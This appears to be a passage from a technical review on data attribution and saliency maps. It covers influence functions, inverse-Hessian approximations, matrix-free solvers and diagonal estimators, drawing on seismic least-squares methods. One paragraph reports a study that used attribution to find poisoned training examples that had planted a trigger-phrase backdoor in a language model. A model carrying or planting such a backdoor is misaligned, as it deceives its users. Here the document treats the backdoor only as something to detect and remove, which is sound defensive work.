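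In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They then took questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether the ten training sentences that each attribution method ranked highest came from the removed set. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical constructions, and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, was best on facts.

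The best results were uneven. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the right construction, but for reflexive pronouns at most 30% did. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns. For facts, the best score was 35%. Some apparent errors were still relevant, since a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed per setting, and influence estimates can vary with the seed.

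### The cost of the inverse

In the setup used by Heo and colleagues, one GPT-2 training gradient contains about 81 million numbers and takes up 162 megabytes in half precision. The full Hessian would have more than 6 × 10¹⁵ entries, so nobody computes it. K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate it with one or two extra passes through the training data, and the result can be reused for every test question. ASTRA adds a few hundred steps for each test question.

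Searching a whole dataset requires a gradient for every example, with or without the inverse. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 62.4 gigabytes. Heo and colleagues multiply the two gradients being compared by H^(−1/2). Influence is then their inner product, so it is gradient similarity under a different metric. They then keep only the most important directions and store one bit for each, which reduces each gradient to about 116 kilobytes. On GPT-2, this method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 kilobytes per example than the other compression methods did with 1,536 kilobytes.

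### Where similarity does as well, and where influence fails

Li and colleagues compared the two rankings on a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute the Hessian accurately. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the effect of one training step and the inverse-Hessian estimate was only 0.043, so a method that predicts one well can be nearly useless for predicting the other.

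In a more practical test, they mislabeled 20% of the images in a training set and used attribution to find those images. They scored the resulting rankings by average precision, which is about 0.2 for guessing. They also varied the test quantity that each method differentiated.

| Method | Loss | Score of the correct class | Its lead over the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, one checkpoint | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
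| TracIn, several checkpoints | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| LiSSA, with inverse | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Using the inverse was clearly better with the usual loss, but TracIn did as well without an inverse when each method used its best loss. Removing the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful and retraining raised accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 for LiSSA. But Li and colleagues ran LiSSA for only 50 steps, which may have left its inverse heavily damped.

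TracIn also did best at finding poisoned examples that had taught a language model to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase. Removing the 10% of examples it ranked highest and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 5%, about the same as removing all the poisoned examples. TRAK and similarity at one checkpoint both found few of them, even though TRAK uses an inverse, so using several checkpoints probably mattered more here than the inverse. TRAK's projection may have hurt its results, since *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that this step can add significant error.

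The inverse also adds little in some fine-tuning experiments. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments on selecting training data, K-FAC gave no consistent improvement over plain gradient products and took much more computation. It suggests that K-FAC added little because the fine-tuning method, LoRA, changes the weights in only a few directions, which may already capture most of the relevant curvature.

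Yu and colleagues also taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of these documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 70% to 45%, and the share that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. In a test with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of irrelevant documents that imitated the test questions, plain similarity recovered 1% of the relevant documents. It recovered all of them, without any inverse, when it used the log-odds and the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces.

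A method can also score poorly because the test measures something the method wasn't designed to predict. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, took one training step on each method's top ten passages and measured how much the probability of a generated sentence changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia text, the change was 8.9% with TrackStar's passages and 8.8% with random ones. This test measures the effect of a single step, while TrackStar's inverse is meant to predict the effect of retraining. Berdoz and colleagues also ran a retraining test on a second model, trained on literary texts, and removing TrackStar's passages raised the loss less than removing those chosen by their own method. However, they tested only four sentences.

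## What a corrected attribution requires

A researcher computing the least-squares version of a gradient map has to choose what to invert, solve a large system of equations, and check how much of the answer came from the network. Standard software covers each step. The complete procedure is adapted from least-squares migration, and published work on networks has used only parts of it.

### Deciding whether to invert

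The researcher should first write down the claim. If the claim is that brightening a patch of fur would raise the "dog" score, the gradient is the right quantity without correction, and the researcher can test the claim by changing the input. For a weather model, Higgs and colleagues suggest intensifying a low-pressure system that the saliency map highlights and checking whether the forecast winds strengthen, as they physically should.

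SmoothGrad reduces noise in a gradient map by averaging the model's gradients at many noisy copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. It is therefore still an adjoint, not an inverse, and it supports a sensitivity claim about the smoothed model. Averaging absolute values instead gives a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

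Contribution claims need a baseline and a path, and association claims need data about the target. An inverse is needed to determine which input change would produce a given change in the network's features, as many content claims require.

### Setting up the problem

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| J | The Jacobian from the input to the chosen features, at one input | From a photograph's pixels to 512 features in a late layer |
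| δ | The unknown input change | A change in the pixels |
| t | The target feature change | The features with a collar on the dog, minus those without it |
| C | The covariance of the inputs | How pixels vary together in photographs |
| λ | The squared error to expect in each feature | The average error of the linear approximation |

The best δ comes close to producing t and is also plausible for real inputs. It minimizes

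‖Jδ − t‖² + λ δᵀC⁻¹δ,

and the solution is (JᵀJ + λC⁻¹)⁻¹Jᵀt. This is the covariance-weighted inverse from the theory section, with the same error variance λ for every feature. If some features have larger errors than others, the researcher can first divide each feature, and its row of J, by its typical error.

Because a network has no measurement noise, λ has to describe other error, usually mainly the gap between Jδ and the true change in the features. A researcher can estimate this gap by drawing typical input changes v, comparing Jv with f(x + v) − f(x), and averaging the squared difference per feature. If λ is too low, the inversion can greatly amplify the error along directions with small singular values. With C = I, it can multiply an error in t by up to 1/(2√λ), which is about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and 16 for λ = 0.001.

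C is harder to obtain. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries. A common simplification is to assume that the covariance of two pixels depends only on their relative position, so a Fourier transform can apply C quickly. Another is to replace C⁻¹ with a penalty on rough images. Using only training inputs near the one in question, as PatternLocal does, would also work here if there are enough of them.

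The researcher's choice of C can determine much of the resulting image. Suppose a feature depends only on the first of two pixels, and the pixels have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. If the feature rises by 1 and λ is tiny, the solution is (1, 0.9). This is a sensible estimate of the input, but the second pixel's 0.9 comes from the correlation and is not evidence that the network used that pixel.

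### Solving it with forward and backward passes

LSQR and the conjugate-gradient method solve such problems without building J. In each iteration, a JVP carries a trial input change forward to the features, and a VJP carries a feature mismatch back to the input. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) explains that a VJP requires a forward pass that stores activations, then a backward pass, while a JVP requires one forward pass and no storage. Because the input stays fixed, the program can store the activations once. Twenty iterations then take about 40 passes, while integrated gradients with 300 steps takes 600.

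Building J takes one VJP per feature, which is impractical for a layer with 50,000 features. For ten class scores, ten VJPs give the whole matrix, and any standard solver can then compute the corrected attribution.

If C = BBᵀ, the program can also avoid computing C⁻¹ by substituting δ = Bw and minimizing ‖JBw − t‖² + λ‖w‖². It then applies B before each JVP and Bᵀ after each VJP.

Roy, Hauberg and Krämer (2025), in *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers*, provide software for problems of this form. They use LSMR, a close relative of LSQR, and have applied it to constrained training of networks with up to 50 million parameters, though not to attribution. They prefer it to conjugate gradients on JᵀJ, which squares the singular values and so needs twice the numerical precision. A condition number of 10⁴ becomes 10⁸, too large for the roughly seven digits of single precision. They write the penalty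 as λ²‖x‖², so a user would have to enter the square root of the λ used here.

Twenty iterations are not always enough. With C = I, the standard error bound for conjugate gradients guarantees an error below 1% after 20 iterations if λ is at least about a fiftieth of the largest squared singular value. If λ is a millionth of that value, the bound guarantees almost nothing. The solver may still be accurate if only a few singular values are large, but the researcher should check that the map has stopped changing.

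Some problems may not need an explicit penalty. LSMR returns the smallest solution when many fit equally well, and *Scalable learning of potentials to predict time-dependent Hartree-Fock dynamics* (2024) reports that adding a penalty did not improve results on a chemistry problem. For photographs, however, the smallest change is often speckle, so preferring the smallest solution is also a choice of prior.

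### The cheaper diagonal correction

The counterpart of illumination compensation divides each pixel of the adjoint image Jᵀt by the matching diagonal entry of JᵀJ plus a damping term. Random probes can estimate these diagonal entries. The program draws a vector z with a random +1 or −1 for each feature, computes Jᵀz with one VJP, squares every entry, and averages the squares over many draws.

This works because the entry of Jᵀz for pixel j is ΣᵢJᵢⱼzᵢ. Its square contains the diagonal entry, ΣᵢJᵢⱼ², and cross terms JᵢⱼJₖⱼzᵢzₖ that average to zero. The typical relative error after s draws is at most √(2/s), or 32% for 20 draws and 10% for 200. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa note in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) that random estimates are often accurate to only a few digits, which is enough for adjusting brightness. They also explain that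 the probes should be random because any fixed set misses the important directions of some matrix.

A better-known estimator works for any square matrix, and *Make the most of what you have* (2025) gives it in two lines of code. It draws random signs w for the pixels and averages w times JᵀJw, entry by entry. Here it can be much less accurate than squaring Jᵀz. Suppose one feature adds up 10,000 pixels, so that every diagonal entry is 1. Squaring Jᵀz gives exactly 1 after a single draw, while one draw of the better-known estimator has a typical error of 100. *A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator* (2022) proves that the known error bound for the better-known estimator cannot be improved.

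The variance of the second estimator is still useful because, as *Stochastic diagonal estimation* (2022) notes, it reflects how much of the matrix lies off the diagonal. At each pixel, it equals the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries in the pixel's row of JᵀJ. If this variance is small compared with the square of the diagonal entry, dividing by the diagonal is nearly a full inversion. In the example, the variance is 9,999 and the squared diagonal entry is 1, so dividing by the diagonal is not close to a full inversion.

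The table compares the two corrections with the plain adjoint image, assuming light damping and C = I.

| What the map starts from | Diagonal correction | Full inversion |
|---|---|---|
| One class score | Reverses the order of brightness | Same picture as the gradient |
| Several features that depend on separate pixels | Evens out brightness | Evens out brightness |
| Several features that share pixels | Evens out brightness but leaves the mixing | Also reduces the mixing |

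Dividing by the diagonal entries, as in the first row, can reverse the ranking of pixels. For a single score with gradient (10, 0.1), those entries are 100 and 0.01, so the division gives (0.1, 10), and the least influential pixel becomes the brightest. Full inversion only rescales the gradient here.

### Testing the code and the resolution

Three seismic checks carry over to networks. The dot-product test works the same way, with J in place of L. Roy and colleagues call hand-written transposes "a common source of error" and use automatic differentiation to produce them. The test is still worthwhile if the code contains custom backward rules or applies B in one direction but omits Bᵀ in the other. To check J itself, the researcher should also compare Jv with [f(x + hv) − f(x)]/h for a small h.

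In a point-spread test, the researcher brightens one pixel or small patch, carries that change forward with a JVP, and carries the result back with a VJP.

Putting the same change through the whole inversion gives one column of the resolution matrix,

R = (JᵀJ + λC⁻¹)⁻¹JᵀJ.

If R were the identity, the inversion would recover every input change perfectly. For the two instruments in the first section, with C = I, R is as follows.

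| λ | R | Sum of the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [[0.50, 0.45], [0.45, 0.50]] | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | [[0.92, 0.08], [0.08, 0.92]] | 1.83 |

The sum of the diagonal is roughly the number of independent quantities that the inversion can recover. With λ = 0.1 the sum is only one, so the instruments effectively measure only the total. For a large network, averaging wᵀRw over random probes w can estimate the sum, and each probe requires one full solve.

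R also shows what the prior added. In the example with correlated pixels, R is close to [[1, 0], [0.9, 0]]. The second column is zero, so changing the second pixel by itself would not affect the map, and that pixel's brightness in the map must come from C. If a bright area has near-zero diagonal entries in R, its brightness may also come from C.

All of these calculations treat the linear approximation as exact. To test it, the researcher can add the recovered δ to the input, run the network, and compare the change in the features with t. If they disagree, the researcher can aim for a smaller t or recompute J after each step. Even a good match does not mean δ is realistic, since tiny speckles can change a network's features considerably without visibly changing the photograph.

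### Second-order saliency

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, added curvature to saliency maps. Their map shows the change Δ that maximizes

gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − λ₂‖Δ‖²,

where g is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the input and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a ReLU network, they proved that H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the class scores and p contains the class probabilities. H is therefore a normal operator with an output metric, the same Fisher metric that Fisher Scope uses.

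The solution, however, is (2λ₂I − H)⁻¹g, and the minus sign reverses the effect H has in a damped inverse. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0 in another. The rule Singla and colleagues used to set λ₂ then gives 2λ₂ = 30, so the method multiplies the two parts of the gradient by 1/20 and 1/30. A damped inverse, (H + 30I)⁻¹, would multiply them by 1/40 and 1/30. Second-order saliency therefore gives more weight to the directions that the adjoint already emphasises. This suits its purpose of finding the change that raises the loss most, but it does not remove blur.

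Singla and colleagues also worked out when curvature matters. Suppose the network is nearly certain of one class and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. With c classes, the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is then about c times the next largest, and backpropagation turns its eigenvector into g. With many classes, H therefore acts almost entirely along g, and including it only rescales the map.

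Real networks rarely spread the remaining probability evenly, but the prediction held for ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs. The first- and second-order maps were nearly the same when confidence was high and differed considerably when it was low. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order map is more faithful when confidence is low, but they did not measure this because they considered how to evaluate saliency maps quantitatively an open problem. Their cleanest pictures came from adding a penalty that sets most pixels to zero, which is another case of a prior improving how a map looks.

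### Learned inverse Hessians

Seismic researchers have trained networks to approximate the inverse of LᵀL. In *Robust Full Waveform Inversion with Deep Hessian Deblurring*, Alfarhan, Ravasi and colleagues (2024) start with the gradient from full-waveform inversion, which is roughly LᵀL applied to the true correction. They apply LᵀL again, which blurs the gradient a second time, and train a network to recover the gradient from the result. They then apply the network to the gradient itself to remove the first blur and estimate the true correction.

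On a standard synthetic model, the inversion converged faster than with two established methods, even after counting the extra wave simulations. On North Sea field data, it converged faster than with the simpler of the two in the lowest and highest frequency bands and slightly slower in the middle one. The network needed retraining from scratch for each band, and Alfarhan and colleagues warn that it may not restore detail missing from its training images.

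The same trick would be easy to try on a gradient map, but this limitation could be severe. In the theory section's example, two equally strong patterns appeared in the adjoint image with strengths 100 and 0.01. In a doubly blurred image, they would have strengths 10,000 and 0.0001, so the correction network would have to learn about the weak pattern from a signal a hundred million times smaller than the strong pattern's.

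In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network and Sparse Least Squares Migration*, Liu, Chen and Schuster (2020) learn the blur itself as a set of filters fitted to the migration image. This avoids solving the wave equation, but the result only approximates the true reflectivity. The nearest equivalents for image classifiers are Shu's repair maps and an earlier method that learns a scale and an offset for each channel of the backward signal, both described in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026).

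A learned substitute for the forward operator needs a separate check on its derivatives. In *Neural Operators with Accurate Jacobian for High-Fidelity Image-Domain Seismic Inversion*, Park, Erdinc and colleagues trained networks to predict migration images and then inverted the networks to find underground wave speeds.

| Training | Misfit to the image | Error in the wave speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 0.28 | 0.29 |
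| Also derivatives in 8 directions | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Also derivatives in 64 directions | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The 8 or 64 directions were the leading eigenvectors of the average JᵀJ. Training on derivatives clearly helped on this test example, but increasing the number of directions from 8 to 64 improved the fit without reducing the error in the wave speeds. Park and colleagues suggest using such networks as preconditioners, where a mistake would mainly slow the inversion.

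### Preconditioning an attribution path

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, use a damped inverse inside integrated gradients. Instead of a straight line to a black image, their path leads towards an input for which the classifier finds all classes equally likely. At each step, they use conjugate gradients to solve

(G + λI + γSᵀS)v = g + γ′SᵀSx,

where G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, g is the gradient of the mismatch with the next target prediction, and S measures the roughness of an image. The weights γ and γ′ favour smooth steps and smooth images. The result v sets the direction of the path. The scores themselves are still ordinary gradients of the class score, multiplied by the steps and added up, so they support contribution claims.

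Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six classifiers. In an insertion test, they started with a blurred photograph and restored the highest-scoring pixels first. One measure is based on how quickly the class probability rises, and another also takes into account whether it rises in proportion to the pixels' scores. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-18, where higher values are better.

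| Method | Speed of the rise | Also in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| BlurIG, a path through blurred copies | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.597 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.541 | 0.601 |

The best method depends on the measure. BlurIG led on the first measure, perhaps because that test also uses blurring, while FRInGe beat all ten competitors on the second for five of the six classifiers.

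The inversion probably doesn't explain the improvement. FRInGe-B merges all the other classes into one, which gives G a rank of one, so without the smoothness terms the solve would only rescale g. Yet FRInGe-B did better than the full method on three of the four insertion and deletion measures for five classifiers, though Martino and Tschiatschek tuned the two versions separately. Removing the smoothness terms from the full method made the maps speckled and lowered their scores. A path with smoothing but no inversion would test the explanation more directly, but Martino and Tschiatschek show one for only a single photograph.

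The full method is also slow because it repeats the solve at every step of the path. On an H100 GPU, it took 44 to 319 seconds per photograph, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 steps.

### Evaluating a content claim

There is no agreed ground truth for what a feature represents, so a corrected map cannot be scored the way a seismic image of a synthetic model can. A researcher can, however, create a case with a known answer, for example by digitally adding a collar to a photograph of a dog and using the resulting change in features as t. Solving for δ should then recover the collar.

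The Jacobian J should be computed from the photograph without the collar, so that it contains no information about the collar. This avoids the problem in Shu's experiments, where the source image's own Jacobians supplied most of the picture. The researcher should compare the result with the plain adjoint image Jᵀt to see whether inverting helped, and with the result for an unrelated t to see what the prior produces by itself.

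If the corrected map shows the collar and the uncorrected map doesn't, the features carry recoverable information about it. This doesn't establish that any one feature represents collars, because the inversion combines all 512. To test whether a single unit does, the researcher would have to add and remove collars in many photographs, do the same with other objects of similar shape and colour, and measure how the unit responds.
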